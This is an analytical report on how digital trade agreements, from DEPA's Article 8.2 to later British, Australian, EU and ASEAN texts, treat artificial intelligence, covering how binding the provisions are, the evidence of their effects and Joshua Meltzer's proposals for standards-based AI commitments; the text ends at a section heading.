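# AI rules in digital trade agreements: the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement and its successors

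## What does the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement say about AI, and how binding is it?

The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) is a digital trade treaty that Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in June 2020. South Korea and Costa Rica joined later. One of its articles covers artificial intelligence (AI), as do articles in several later trade agreements. These articles are among the earliest of the few treaty commitments governments have made on AI.

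A free trade agreement (FTA) is a treaty in which two or more countries lower barriers to trade with each other. These barriers are traditionally tariffs and quotas on goods, but domestic rules can also keep foreign sellers out. A software company that must keep servers in every country where it has customers, or pass a separate audit in each, faces a cost much like a tariff. This is why recent FTAs often have a digital trade chapter. A digital economy agreement (DEA) is a treaty, or an addition to an FTA, devoted entirely to digital trade and cooperation on digital regulation. In slides on Singapore's DEAs, Choy (2022) described them as "living" agreements that build on the e-commerce chapters of existing FTAs.

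New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade explained why a small trading country wanted such a treaty in its *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement National Interest Analysis* (2020). Digital trade had outgrown the existing global rules, and progress at the World Trade Organization (WTO) was slow because new rules need the consensus of many members. Existing free trade agreements covered electronic commerce but gave governments no forum for newer issues. New Zealand's digital exporters also tend to be small firms, which suffer more than large ones from differences between national rules. The ministry hoped that a first text, written with two like-minded partners, would influence larger negotiations later.

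DEPA has sixteen modules. The early ones cover paperless trade, digital products, data, consumer trust and digital identities; the last five cover administration, transparency, disputes, exceptions and final provisions. *The DEPA at work* (Honey, 2021) lists AI as one topic within Module 8, "Emerging Trends and Technologies", beside financial technology, government procurement and competition policy. The modular form makes it easy for other governments to copy part of the text into their own agreements, but it does not mean members can choose their modules, and Costa Rica had to accept the whole agreement.

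### Members and applicants

The three founders signed DEPA electronically on 11 June 2020 (12 June in New Zealand). The agreement entered into force for New Zealand and Singapore on 7 January 2021, for Chile on 23 November 2021 and for South Korea on 3 May 2024, according to *DEPA text and resources* from New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade.

Costa Rica's entry took almost four years. Its president and trade minister, Chaves Robles and Tovar Rivera (2025), recounted the process up to the legislature's vote in the bill *Aprobación de la Adhesión de la República de Costa Rica*. The country applied in December 2022 and spent the next two years showing a working group of the existing members how its laws met the agreement. In May 2025 the members invited it to join within twelve months. Ruiz Hidalgo recorded that the legislature approved the accession on 12 May 2026, four days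 before the invitation would have lapsed. Murillo (2026) reported in *País se incorpora al Acuerdo de Asociación de Economía Digital* on 18 September that Costa Rica had officially become a party.

As of September 2026, eight more economies had applied to join, according to the Singapore Ministry of Trade and Industry's page *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA)*: China, Canada, Peru, the United Arab Emirates, El Salvador, Ukraine, Uruguay and Thailand. Peru is the furthest along, having substantively concluded its talks in January 2026.

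The members decide on accessions by consensus, so any member can hold up a candidate. This gives them more leverage over an applicant's AI rules before it joins than the AI article gives them afterwards, but it is unclear whether they use it. Costa Rica had to present its practice in every area that the modules cover, but the examples in the bill are electronic invoicing, consumer protection, personal data and access to digital services, and do not include AI.

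### The AI article

DEPA addresses AI in Article 8.2 rather than in a separate module. The article has four paragraphs and about 150 words in the text of the *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement* published by Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry.

In the first paragraph, the parties recognise that the use of AI has become more widespread in the digital economy. This is a statement of fact and creates no duty.

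In the second, they recognise the importance of ethical and governance frameworks for the "trusted, safe and responsible use" of AI. They also acknowledge the benefits of mutual understanding and of "ultimately ensuring that such frameworks are internationally aligned". The stated purpose of alignment is commercial, to make it easier to adopt and use AI across the parties' territories. Acknowledging these benefits does not commit the parties to pursuing them, and "ultimately" sets no date for alignment.

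The first duty comes in the third paragraph, where the parties "shall endeavour to promote the adoption" of such frameworks. This is a best-endeavour clause, which obliges the parties to try but not to succeed. The task is also modest, because a government can promote a framework by publishing voluntary guidance for companies, without passing a law.

Under the fourth paragraph, parties that adopt a framework "shall endeavour to take into consideration" internationally recognised principles or guidelines, such as explainability, transparency, fairness and human-centred values. The wording is weak because it only requires parties to try to consider the principles. A party could weigh them, reject them all and still comply.

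The article does not define AI, set technical standards or deadlines, provide a test of whether a party has complied, or require anyone to appoint a regulator. The four principles it lists resemble headings in the AI Principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in 2019, but the article does not refer to a particular document.

The same negotiators wrote much firmer text on personal data, in Article 4.2.

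| Matter | AI (Article 8.2) | Personal data (Article 4.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic framework | Parties "shall endeavour to promote" frameworks | Each party "shall adopt or maintain" a legal framework |
| International principles | "Shall endeavour to take into consideration" | "Shall take into account" |
| Compatibility between national rules | Parties acknowledge the benefits of alignment | Each party "shall pursue the development of mechanisms" for compatibility and interoperability |
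| Recognition of certificates | No provision | Parties "shall endeavour to mutually recognise" data protection trustmarks |
| Information for the public | No provision | Each party must publish how individuals can seek remedies and how businesses can comply |

Interoperability here means that different national rules work together, so that compliance in one country counts at least partly in another. Article 4.2 is not especially demanding either, since a footnote lets a party comply through a general privacy law, laws for particular sectors, or laws that enforce companies' voluntary promises. Still, the agreement requires some legal protection for personal data, while it does not require an AI law. The rule on electronic invoicing is stricter still, as each party must base its measures on international standards where they exist.

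Timing probably explains much of the difference between DEPA's privacy and AI provisions. International bodies had been developing privacy principles since around 1980, but the OECD's AI Principles were only one year old when the founders signed DEPA. Firm language on AI would have committed them to rules that did not yet exist.

The AI article also covers less than its wording suggests, because Article 1.1 excludes several fields from most of the agreement. DEPA does not apply to financial services other than electronic payments, so it does not cover a rule on how banks use AI to score borrowers. The AI article also does not cover a government's own purchases of AI systems. The text may still have some influence in these fields. In the Asamblea Legislativa de Costa Rica's *Dictamen Afirmativo de Mayoría* (2025), a committee report on the accession, the country's financial supervisor concluded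 that DEPA would not interfere with its existing powers, but that the agreement's principles could influence financial regulation in the medium or long term, including on the adoption of AI.

New Zealand needed no new legislation to ratify DEPA. Its foreign ministry expected effects of "modest economic significance" because most commitments matched existing policy. It thought larger effects would depend on successful regulatory cooperation and wider adoption of the rules.

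### What the rest of the agreement adds

Several general provisions apply to AI. Module 12 creates a Joint Committee of government representatives, which decides by consensus. The committee can consider amendments, develop arrangements for carrying out the agreement and set up subsidiary bodies. It could therefore create a working group on AI without amending the treaty.

Under Article 12.5, the parties must cooperate to put the agreement into practice. Cooperation may include talks between regulators and "formal cooperation, such as mutual recognition, equivalence or harmonisation". Mutual recognition means that countries accept each other's tests, audits or certificates. Two DEPA members could, for instance, agree that an audit of a hiring algorithm in one country satisfies the audit requirement in the other. The agreement gives them a place to negotiate such an arrangement but does not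 oblige them to conclude one. Each party must also report on its plans and progress at every meeting of the Joint Committee, though after the first meeting the parties decide when to meet.

The transparency rules in Module 13 have more force. Each party must promptly publish its laws and regulations on any matter that DEPA covers, including AI laws that affect digital trade. When possible, it must publish proposals in advance and, where appropriate, give companies and other parties a reasonable opportunity to comment. Under Article 13.5, a party must notify another party, "to the extent possible", of any measure that might materially affect the working of the agreement or substantially affect the other party's interests. If another party asks about a measure, it must provide information and answer questions, and this duty has no such qualifier.

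DEPA's firmest obligations on AI regulators are procedural. Article 8.2 leaves governments almost free to decide what an AI law contains, but they must publish the law and explain it to the other members on request.

### Dispute settlement and the 2023 Protocol

Under DEPA's dispute settlement procedure, a party can challenge another's compliance with the agreement through consultation, optional mediation and, if these fail, binding arbitration.

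Annex 14-A of the 2020 text exempted four articles from the dispute settlement procedure. These covered equal treatment of digital products, products that use cryptography, cross-border data transfers and the location of computing facilities. In these articles the founders only affirmed commitments they had made elsewhere, and another annex stated that the articles created no rights or obligations under DEPA. Neither annex listed Article 8.2, which covers AI. A party could therefore bring a dispute about AI from the start, but not one about data flows, even though the wording on data flows was much stronger.

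The founders removed this oddity with a Protocol signed on 15 July 2023. It turned the four articles into direct obligations, deleted the exception from Article 14.3, which sets the scope of dispute settlement, and ended both annexes. It did not amend Article 8.2. The Protocol took effect on 20 March 2024 according to the general DEPA page of New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, or on 19 March according to the ministry's treaty register entry, *Protocol to the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement*. South Korea and Costa Rica acceded to both texts, so the same rules apply to all five members.

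Dispute settlement now covers nearly the whole agreement, including the AI article. The Protocol made the rules on data and digital products enforceable but left the AI commitments as weak as before. Unlike some other agreements, DEPA does not bar governments from demanding access to software source code as a condition of market access.

### How a complaint about an AI law would go

Suppose one member, A, adopts a law requiring companies to register any AI system they use to select job applicants. The law contains nothing on explainability, transparency, fairness or human-centred values. Another member, B, whose companies sell such systems in A, complains that A has ignored the principles in Article 8.2.

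B first requests consultations in writing. A has seven days to reply and must normally begin talks within 30 days. B can propose mediation, which A may decline. If they have not settled the matter 60 days after A received the request, B can ask for a tribunal of three arbitrators. B can do this only if A has adopted the law, because a tribunal cannot review a proposal. The tribunal has 150 days from the appointment of its last member to present an initial report and normally another 30 to present the final one. If each step takes its allotted time, B gets a ruling nine or ten months after requesting consultations.

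B would probably lose. A could first argue that a registration law is not an "AI Governance Framework" in the sense of Article 8.2, so the paragraph on principles does not apply. If the tribunal rejected that argument, B would still have to show that A made no real effort to consider the principles, and their absence from the law does not prove this. A could answer with a consultation paper or an internal memorandum in which officials discussed the OECD principles and decided that registration mattered more. A could also cite Article 4.2 as evidence that the negotiators chose a stronger verb when they wanted one, since the tribunal must follow the usual rules of treaty interpretation, under which the surrounding text counts as context.

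"Shall endeavour" is still a legal duty, and B might win in an extreme case, for example if A's minister had forbidden officials to look at any foreign or international guidance. But B would gain little by winning. A would have to correct the breach, which it could do by considering the principles properly and then keeping the same law. If A refused, B could suspend benefits of equivalent effect, starting if practicable with the same subject matter, which here means B's own promise to try to consider AI principles. B could suspend benefits in other subjects if the circumstances were serious enough, but it would need to put a value on the harm caused by A's failure to consider the principles.

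Many trade agreements let a party claim that a measure has deprived it of an expected benefit, even if the measure breaches no rule. DEPA's article on carrying out rulings mentions this type of claim, known as "nullification or impairment", and refers to Article 14.3 for its meaning. But neither the original Article 14.3 nor the Protocol's version provides for such a claim.

B would have a much better case if A had failed to publish the law or refused to answer questions about it. If the law treated foreign software worse than domestic software, B could also rely on the equal-treatment article, which the Protocol made enforceable.

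### AI cooperation under DEPA

Because the AI article is so hard to enforce, its practical value depends mostly on what the members do together. The DEPA press releases that New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade lists, up to January 2026, cover negotiations, the signing of the agreement and new members, but not joint work on AI. A news search also turned up no public record of AI cooperation under the agreement.

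Some AI projects may have taken place without publicity. The members must report to the Joint Committee on implementation, but DEPA does not require them to publish those reports, and regulators can exchange views informally. However, a government trying to persuade its legislature to join would have had good reason to mention any results. In their explanatory statement, Chaves Robles and Tovar Rivera presented DEPA as a way to promote ethical and regulatory frameworks for AI and to attract investment in the technology, but they cited no AI project that the existing members had carried out in the four years since the agreement first took effect.

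## How have later trade agreements dealt with AI, and has it had any effect?

In DEPA's AI article, the members promise to try to promote governance frameworks, but the article names no joint activity. Later agreements list things the parties can do together, such as sharing research or working on technical standards, and a few describe the kind of AI regulation the parties favour. The verbs that determine how binding the commitments are have changed much less.

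*AI-Related Disciplines* (Li and Tanita, 2024) compares the AI provisions of DEPA and four agreements that followed it in 2020–22: Australia–Singapore, UK–Singapore, New Zealand–UK and Korea–Singapore. The provisions are about 150 to 350 words long, and none defines AI. In all five, the parties make only a best-endeavour promise to consider international principles. Later agreements, such as Australia–UAE and UK–India, mostly rework the same material.

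### The Australian and Singaporean texts

Australia and Singapore signed their DEA in August 2020, two months after DEPA. The DEA's AI article, Article 31, was the first to encourage the parties to exchange information on AI, according to Li and Tanita. It also covers commercial opportunities and collaboration between governments, researchers and companies.

Korea and Singapore copied the opening of that article word for word in 2022, and the rest of their Article 14.28 is close to DEPA. In the draft *Korea-Singapore Digital Partnership Agreement* from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, which is marked as not the final signed version, the parties "shall endeavour" to collaborate on AI governance frameworks, consider international principles and share experience of regulation. They replaced DEPA's "ultimately" with "as far as possible" in the wording on aligning frameworks, which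 drops the idea that full alignment is the goal.

Australia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed to firmer wording than "shall endeavour". Under Article 12.24 of *Australia-UAE CEPA Chapter 12 Digital Trade*, published by Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, the parties "shall cooperate" by sharing research and industry practices, promoting safe and responsible AI, and encouraging commercial opportunities. A government that did nothing would breach this duty, and its partner could prove inaction more easily than a lack of effort. But the duty applies only "in accordance with their respective relevant policies", and it has no deadline or minimum level of cooperation, so an annual seminar might be enough. For governance frameworks, the article uses the weaker "shall endeavour".

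### The British texts

The United Kingdom's agreements go further into what AI regulation should look like. In Article 8.61-R of the *Digital Economy Agreement* (2023) from the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, which took effect in June 2022, Britain and Singapore "shall endeavour, where appropriate, to develop" governance frameworks, where DEPA's members need only try to promote them. The two governments also recognise the importance of three features:

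- risk-based regulation, which puts heavier duties on riskier uses, and which should rest on industry-led standards (technical specifications that companies take the lead in drafting);
- technological interoperability and neutrality, so that rules do not favour one technology over another;
- the principles and guidelines of relevant international bodies.

The parties only "recognise the importance" of these features. If Britain banned every use of emotion-recognition software at work without assessing the risks of each, Singapore could say the ban went against the spirit of the article but could not show a breach.

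Under the same article, cooperation "may include" a long list of activities and topics, among them joint trials of AI systems, enforcement, unintended bias and algorithmic transparency (openness about how an automated system reaches its results). Officials may therefore discuss algorithmic transparency, but the article does not require companies to explain their systems' results to anyone.

New Zealand and Britain signed a similar text in February 2022, the same month as Britain and Singapore. Article 15.19 of the New Zealand–Britain agreement covers emerging technologies, which are defined to include AI. Li and Tanita found in it the same support for risk-based regulation and the same interest in industry-led standards and algorithmic transparency. Under the article, the parties should also consider the work of the OECD and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a forum that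 Canada and France started.

Britain's agreement with India says less about AI. Article 12.17 in *Chapter 12 Digital Trade* from India's Department of Commerce keeps the same structure but omits risk-based regulation and shortens "industry-led technical standards" to "technical standards". Presumably one of the two governments did not want to endorse a regulatory method, though the text gives no reason. The chapter also applies only to measures of central government and bodies with powers delegated by it, so it would not cover an AI law passed by an Indian state. If either party later agrees stronger rules on data with another country, it must consult its partner about extending them, but the chapter has no such clause for AI.

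| Agreement | Year signed | Main verb on AI | Activities named | Dispute settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia–Singapore, Art. 31 | 2020 | Best-endeavour wording on principles | Sharing information, commercialisation, research links | Depends on the FTA it amends |
| UK–Singapore, Art. 8.61-R | 2022 | "Shall endeavour, where appropriate"; "recognise" for risk-based rules | Sharing regulatory experience, standards, bias, joint trials, investment | Depends on the FTA it amends |
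| New Zealand–UK, Art. 15.19 | 2022 | Best-endeavour wording on principles | Ethical use, bias, standards, algorithmic transparency | Depends on the FTA's dispute chapter |
| Korea–Singapore, Art. 14.28 (draft text) | 2022 | "Shall endeavour" | Work in international forums, sharing regulatory experience | Depends on the FTA it amends |
| Australia–UAE, Art. 12.24 | 2024 | "Shall cooperate"; "shall endeavour" for frameworks | Sharing research, safe use, commercialisation | No exclusion in the digital chapter |
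| UK–India, Art. 12.17 | 2025 | "Shall endeavour" | Sharing regulatory experience, bias, standards, research | No exclusion in the digital chapter |

All six articles are part of wider free trade agreements, whose dispute chapters determine whether one party can take another to arbitration over AI. Access to arbitration matters little for "shall endeavour" commitments, because a complainant would face the same difficulty as under DEPA. It matters most for the "shall cooperate" commitment in the Australia–UAE agreement.

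None of the six later agreements adopted DEPA's list of four AI principles, which includes explainability and fairness. Their negotiators added activities and removed DEPA's brief description of what AI systems should be like.

### Standards and certificates

For a company that sells AI abroad, the article on standards may be more useful than the one on AI. Australia and Singapore put standards in a separate article of their agreement, Article 30, next to the AI article. Several later agreements have a similar article that covers conformity assessment, which is the testing, auditing or certification that shows whether a product, service or organisation meets a rule.

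Under the Korea–Singapore draft, each party tries to give "positive consideration" to the other's proposals for cooperation on standards, and to answer requests for information within 60 days if possible. Australia and the UAE must take an active part in international standards bodies "where appropriate", but they commit only to trying to exchange information about accepting each other's test results.

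The EU and Singapore went a little further in Article 23 of their *Agreement on digital trade* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). They "shall endeavour to avail themselves of" mechanisms for recognising each other's conformity assessments, and will try to extend this recognition to services in emerging areas. Many customers use AI as an online service, and the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) covers only goods. None of these standards articles mentions AI, so the parties would still have to agree that, for example, an audit of a medical chatbot falls under them.

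### The newest agreements

The EU–Singapore agreement, now in force, has no AI article but mentions AI twice. In Article 14, the parties affirm their Digital Partnership, a separate arrangement from 2023, as the main framework for cooperation on subjects that include AI. Article 5 bans several kinds of restriction on cross-border data flows. A party may still restrict data to achieve a legitimate public policy objective, and a footnote to the article lists "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" as one such objective.

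That footnote may have more practical effect than any of the AI articles in the table, because it helps a government defend a regulation, while the references to AI in the other agreements encourage governments to cooperate on one. If the EU required developers of medical AI to keep their test data in Europe so that inspectors could reach it, Singapore could challenge the rule as data localisation, because Article 33 applies dispute settlement to the whole agreement. The EU could then rely on the footnote, but it would have to show that the restriction was no greater than necessary and not a disguised barrier to trade.

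The EU and Canada concluded negotiations on a digital trade agreement on 30 October 2026, less than eight months after they began. The European Commission's *EU and Canada conclude negotiations on a digital trade agreement* (2026) describes rules on data flows, electronic contracts and signatures, and consumer protection. Lawyers must still review the text before it is signed. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-European Union Digital Trade Agreement* (2026) lists privacy, cybersecurity and financial regulation among the areas in which Canada keeps its ability to regulate. The page does not mention AI or include the treaty text, so it is unclear whether the agreement has an AI article.

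Members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) signed their Digital Economy Framework Agreement in Manila on 14 November 2026. It is ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding digital economy agreement, and its common rules cover AI, among other subjects (Cepeda, 2026, *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*). The agreement takes effect 180 days after signature, in mid-May 2027.

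Official descriptions give little detail about the ASEAN agreement's AI provisions. ASEAN (2026) listed "emerging technologies such as artificial intelligence" among the areas covered when it announced the end of negotiations. According to *ASEAN Set To Sign Digital Economy Agreement In November* (Abu Hassan, 2026), Singapore's trade ministry said the agreement breaks new ground on AI. Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO (2025), had earlier mentioned provisions on AI governance, but lawyers had not yet checked the text. None of these descriptions includes the verbs that would show how strongly the AI provisions bind members. The agreement as a whole is described as "legally binding", but DEPA is also a binding treaty, and its AI article is weak.

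Implementation may also be uneven, because countries that are ready can start an initiative and let others join later. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, told reporters that the priority projects could include digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents, but his examples did not include AI.

### How common AI provisions are

So far, few trade agreements mention AI. As of January 2025, 16 agreements worldwide did, about 2.5 per cent of the total, according to a count by staff of the United Nations' regional commission for Asia and the Pacific (ESCAP) in IPS's *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements* (2025). Fourteen of the 16 came from economies in Asia and the Pacific. The first was the China–Mauritius FTA of 2019.

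Of the 14 Asia-Pacific agreements, nine had provisions specifically on AI, and the other five included it only as part of broader cooperation. Six of the nine did not specify which international frameworks the parties should use. The ESCAP staff counted UK–Singapore among the three that do, but that agreement's AI article mentions the Global Partnership only as an example of a forum in which to participate.

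Least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and Pacific island economies were mostly missing, except for Cambodia, which had an agreement with the UAE. If AI trade rules keep spreading by copying, these countries will be offered texts that others wrote. The ESCAP staff also noted that many developing countries lack the expertise and institutions to negotiate AI rules.

The count is nearly two years old. The UK–India, EU–Singapore and ASEAN agreements have been signed since, which would bring the total to at least 19 if the ASEAN text mentions AI, as officials say it does. The ASEAN agreement may matter more for the countries it covers than for its addition to the total, because it brings in several poorer economies at once.

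### The ECIPE study of trade effects

The main statistical evidence comes from the European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), a think tank in Brussels. In *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs*, Sisto and van der Marel tested whether unenforceable provisions still increase trade. They found that binding provisions are associated with about 13 per cent more trade in AI-intensive sectors, and non-binding provisions with about 12 per cent more.

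The study's treaty data come from TAPED, a University of Lucerne database that records digital trade provisions in more than 430 agreements. The study covers 22 types of provision in five groups: customs duties on digital goods, data protection, data flows, newer data and AI issues, and intellectual property. The resulting dataset has 537 provisions from 137 agreements.

TAPED classifies each provision as hard or soft by its wording. Provisions that use "shall" or "must" count as hard. Soft provisions include those that use "recognise the importance", "promote" or "shall endeavour", and most promises to cooperate unless the treaty sets out a defined framework and timetable. About 60 per cent of the provisions were hard, but the AI articles in the table above are soft by this test, probably including the "shall cooperate" article in Australia–UAE.

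For each pair of countries and each year, Sisto and van der Marel converted the number of provisions into two "depth" scores between 0 and 1, a score for hard provisions and another for soft. They used a 2021 Eurostat survey of European firms to identify AI-intensive sectors, defined as those where the share of firms using at least one AI technology was at or above the median. Their OECD trade data cover goods and services up to 2020.

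They put these data into a gravity model, the standard tool for estimating how policy affects trade between two countries. In simplified form:

Xᵢⱼₜ = exp(α₀ + α₁FTAᵢⱼₜ + α₂depthᵢⱼₜ + δᵢₜ + γⱼₜ + θᵢⱼ + controlsᵢⱼₜ) × εᵢⱼₜ

X is exports from country i to country j in year t. FTA shows whether the pair has an agreement with such provisions, and α₂ measures the additional effect of greater depth. The terms δ and γ control for anything that affects all of a country's exports or imports in a given year, such as a recession. θ controls for lasting features of the pair, such as distance or a common language, and ε is the error term. A separate trend for each pair accounts for trade that was already growing. The model therefore compares trade within the same pair as its agreements deepen.

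For binding provisions, the coefficients were 0.150 on depth and −0.026 on having an agreement. At a depth score of 1, the top of the scale, they imply an increase of 13.2 per cent, since exp(0.150 − 0.026) is 1.132. At half that depth, they imply about 5 per cent.

The two main results are significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weak standard. When Sisto and van der Marel tested the groups of provisions separately, binding provisions had a significant effect for customs duties and data protection, and non-binding ones did for data flows and newer data and AI issues. Intellectual property provisions had no significant effect. The result for newer data and AI issues weakened once they controlled for countries' own data rules.

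Some of the robustness checks give less support than the study's conclusion suggests. The estimates held up when four-year intervals replaced annual data, but the main effects were no longer significant when earlier or later values of depth were added to the model. A version with all sectors found a highly significant effect, but of only around 1 per cent. The study's figures of 8.5 to 13.5 per cent come from multiplying by 12.17, the average number of digital trade agreements per country, so they are a poor guide to what one more agreement would do.

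The larger problem is that the study counts provisions that don't mention AI. For example, it classes a ban on customs duties for downloads as "AI-related" because AI companies benefit from it. This is why it has 137 agreements, while ESCAP found only 16 that mention AI. The trade data also end before DEPA first took effect in January 2021, and most of the other AI articles are newer still. The estimates therefore concern digital trade rules in general and provide almost no evidence about articles such as DEPA's Article 8.2.

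Even a better estimate would measure only trade, and more trade does not show that AI systems became safer or that national rules became more alike. Exports of AI services could rise because two countries had aligned their safety rules, because both had dropped them, or because neither taxed downloads. Nor is it clear that similar rules increase trade. In a secondary result of the study, pairs of countries with the same model of data regulation traded slightly less, though the effect was only weakly significant. Compliance costs may explain it, according to the study.

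### Have AI articles changed national policy?

Evidence of an effect on policy, rather than on trade, might be a bill that a government amended after a treaty partner objected, or an official memorandum that gave the AI article as a reason for a rule. Neither Sisto and van der Marel nor the ESCAP staff cite such a case.

The closest evidence of an effect in the ESCAP article is a set of memoranda of understanding on AI cooperation. Korea and Singapore signed one in 2022, and Australia signed one with each of them in 2024. The Australia–Singapore memorandum came four years after the two countries' AI article and may have grown out of it. But Li and Tanita list no agreement with an AI article between Australia and Korea, so governments can evidently cooperate on AI without one.

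South Korea shows how hard it is to tell whether trade agreements affect national AI policy. Its legislature passed a comprehensive AI law, the AI Basic Act, in 2024, the same year DEPA took effect for the country. The timing is consistent with the agreement having influenced the law, but Korea had also been developing its own AI policy. The IPS article presents the law as an example of the domestic frameworks that countries active in these negotiations already have. On that reading, countries write AI into trade agreements because they are already regulating it, and the AI provisions reflect national policy more than they change it.

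## What did Joshua Meltzer propose, and would it work?

The AI articles signed so far mostly commit governments to trying to cooperate. Joshua Meltzer, then a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, wanted trade agreements to go much further. In *Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models* (2023), he proposed a two-tier method for governing large general-purpose systems such as the models behind ChatGPT.

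In the first tier, international forums such as the OECD and the G7, and standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), work out principles, codes and technical standards for AI. In the second tier, governments write the results into FTAs and DEAs as commitments. The forums also let governments try out new kinds of cooperation before putting them into a treaty.

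Meltzer saw economic promise in AI and supported freer trade in AI products. His report discloses that IBM and google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, funded the Brookings programme behind it, and that Meta also donated to Brookings. These companies develop AI and would save money if one audit counted in several countries. Brookings states that the conclusions are the author's alone. Meltzer later edited a Brookings report on North American trade, *USMCA Forward 2026*, in which Anner, Appleton and colleagues note that he had since moved to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. He now works for a company that would benefit from his approach, but he moved there after making the 2023 proposal, and the move is no evidence that Amazon influenced it.

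### Why trade agreements?

Meltzer thought the WTO's existing rules were still useful, but he did not expect its members to agree on new ones for AI. The organisation had struggled with new trade issues for years, and rivalry between the United States and China made agreement even harder. FTAs and DEAs would let smaller groups of willing countries move ahead and adjust as the technology changed.

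His case against a new international AI body is weaker. Several people had proposed one in 2023, and he replied that existing forums were already doing much of the work, such as writing standards for risk management and auditing. But he limited his report to existing institutions, so he did not compare them with a new one. At least one of the proposals he cited was about advanced AI, but he did not cover its most serious risks.

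The WTO's record since then is mixed. *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet* (Kushe and Mugdha, 2025) reports that its talks on electronic commerce, which 91 members had joined by June 2024, have stalled because a single member can block the result. Its committees have been more useful. The WTO's *Trading with Intelligence* (2024) reports that the EU notified a draft of its AI Act, a broad law with the heaviest duties for high-risk uses, to the committee that oversees the TBT Agreement. From March 2022 to June 2023, members discussed a concern about the draft, including its definition of an AI system. Raising a concern gives foreign regulators a hearing before a law is final, though it does not oblige the government to change the law.

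Since 1995, members have notified about 56,000 measures to this committee. About 830 led to formal concerns and only 11 to adjudicated disputes. The economist Daniel Trefler cited this record in an opinion piece for the WTO report. He argued that the committees are suited to AI because they bring technical experts together with officials who understand the social side of a dispute.

### A hiring tool that the present rules miss

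Suppose a company in Singapore sells employers in Chile an online tool that ranks job applicants, and Chile is considering how to regulate it. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report that Google.org also funded, describes two American models. New York City bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has passed an independent bias audit within the past year. Colorado's 2024 law requires developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. If Chile copied New York City and its neighbours copied Colorado, the company would need an audit for Chile and records of its precautions for the neighbouring countries.

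The TBT Agreement is meant to reduce this kind of duplication. It requires WTO members to use international standards as a basis for their technical rules and encourages them to accept each other's tests. The WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, which contains the treaty text, applies these duties to "all products, including industrial and agricultural products". "Products" here means goods, but the Chilean employer is buying access to an online service. If the vendor shipped the same software inside an interview kiosk, the agreement could apply.

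The WTO's services agreement has no comparable rules on technical regulations and standards. Its duties on market access and equal treatment cover only the sectors each member has listed, and 84 of 141 national lists include computer services at least in part. Singapore could argue that downloaded software is a good, but WTO members have debated that question since 1998 without settling it.

### A duty to use international standards

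Meltzer would put a TBT-style duty into trade agreements and extend it to services. Chile's regulator would look for a relevant international standard and base its audit rule on it, adapting the standard where local conditions required. Meltzer would use the TBT Committee's existing principles to decide which bodies can produce such standards. Under those principles, a body should work by consensus and be open to all WTO members. If Chile's rule followed the standard, it would be presumed to comply with the trade agreement, which would make it harder to challenge. The vendor could use the same set of documents in every country that used the standard.

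The duty would not require Chile to regulate hiring tools, because it applies only to rules that a government decides to adopt. It would also leave open the hardest question, which is how large a gap the law should allow between the shares of men and women whom a tool shortlists. Countries would find it much easier to agree on how to compare those shares.

Meltzer recognised this problem in the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a risk management system. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a standard on managing AI risk, ISO/IEC 23894. But it helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, while the EU wants providers to manage risks to people's fundamental rights. European standards bodies could therefore conclude that the international standard is unsuitable and write their own. The TBT Agreement allows this when a standard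 would be ineffective or inappropriate for a government's purpose. A duty modelled on that agreement would therefore be weakest where national rules differ most.

To discourage protectionist use of this freedom, Meltzer would require governments to accept comments when setting domestic standards and to explain their decisions. This might expose bad excuses for protectionism, but it would not resolve sincere disagreements about rights.

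Some scholars the WTO cites consider international standards on ethical questions inappropriate or even impossible, while others, including Meltzer, think the difficulties are manageable in some settings. Standards for terms and definitions are easier to agree on, and some already exist. A shared definition of bias would help the hiring tool's vendor write its documents, but it would not give the vendor a single legal threshold to meet.

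### A duty to assess risk

The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, known as the SPS Agreement, requires governments to base their measures on a risk assessment but lets each government choose how much risk to accept. Meltzer suggested similar commitments for AI. Governments would base their AI rules on a risk assessment, specify the harms they were assessing, and explain any approach that was more restrictive than their chosen level of risk required.

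If Chile banned tools that score applicants' facial expressions in video interviews, it would have to identify the harm, perhaps unfair rejection of people with facial paralysis, and assess how likely it was. Singapore could reply that an annual audit would reduce the risk as much as a ban would. Chile could keep the ban if it accepted almost no risk of this kind and could show that audits would miss too many cases.

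Meltzer's version is softer than the SPS Agreement in one respect, because a government could keep an unnecessarily restrictive rule if it explained why. But even a duty to base rules on a risk assessment can be demanding. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against a European ban on hormone-treated beef because no adequate risk assessment supported it. A government might want to ban facial scoring because it finds the practice degrading, whatever the error rate, and a risk assessment would not capture that objection well. Governments would also struggle to meet the duty when a danger is new and data are scarce, unless negotiators copied the SPS Agreement's allowance for provisional measures when evidence is insufficient.

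Meltzer also proposed that trade agreements refer to the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This would give countries a common method, but a single government would control it. In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. A treaty that referred to the latest version would adopt such changes for every party, including those whose hiring laws depend on measuring discrimination.

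### Accepting foreign audits

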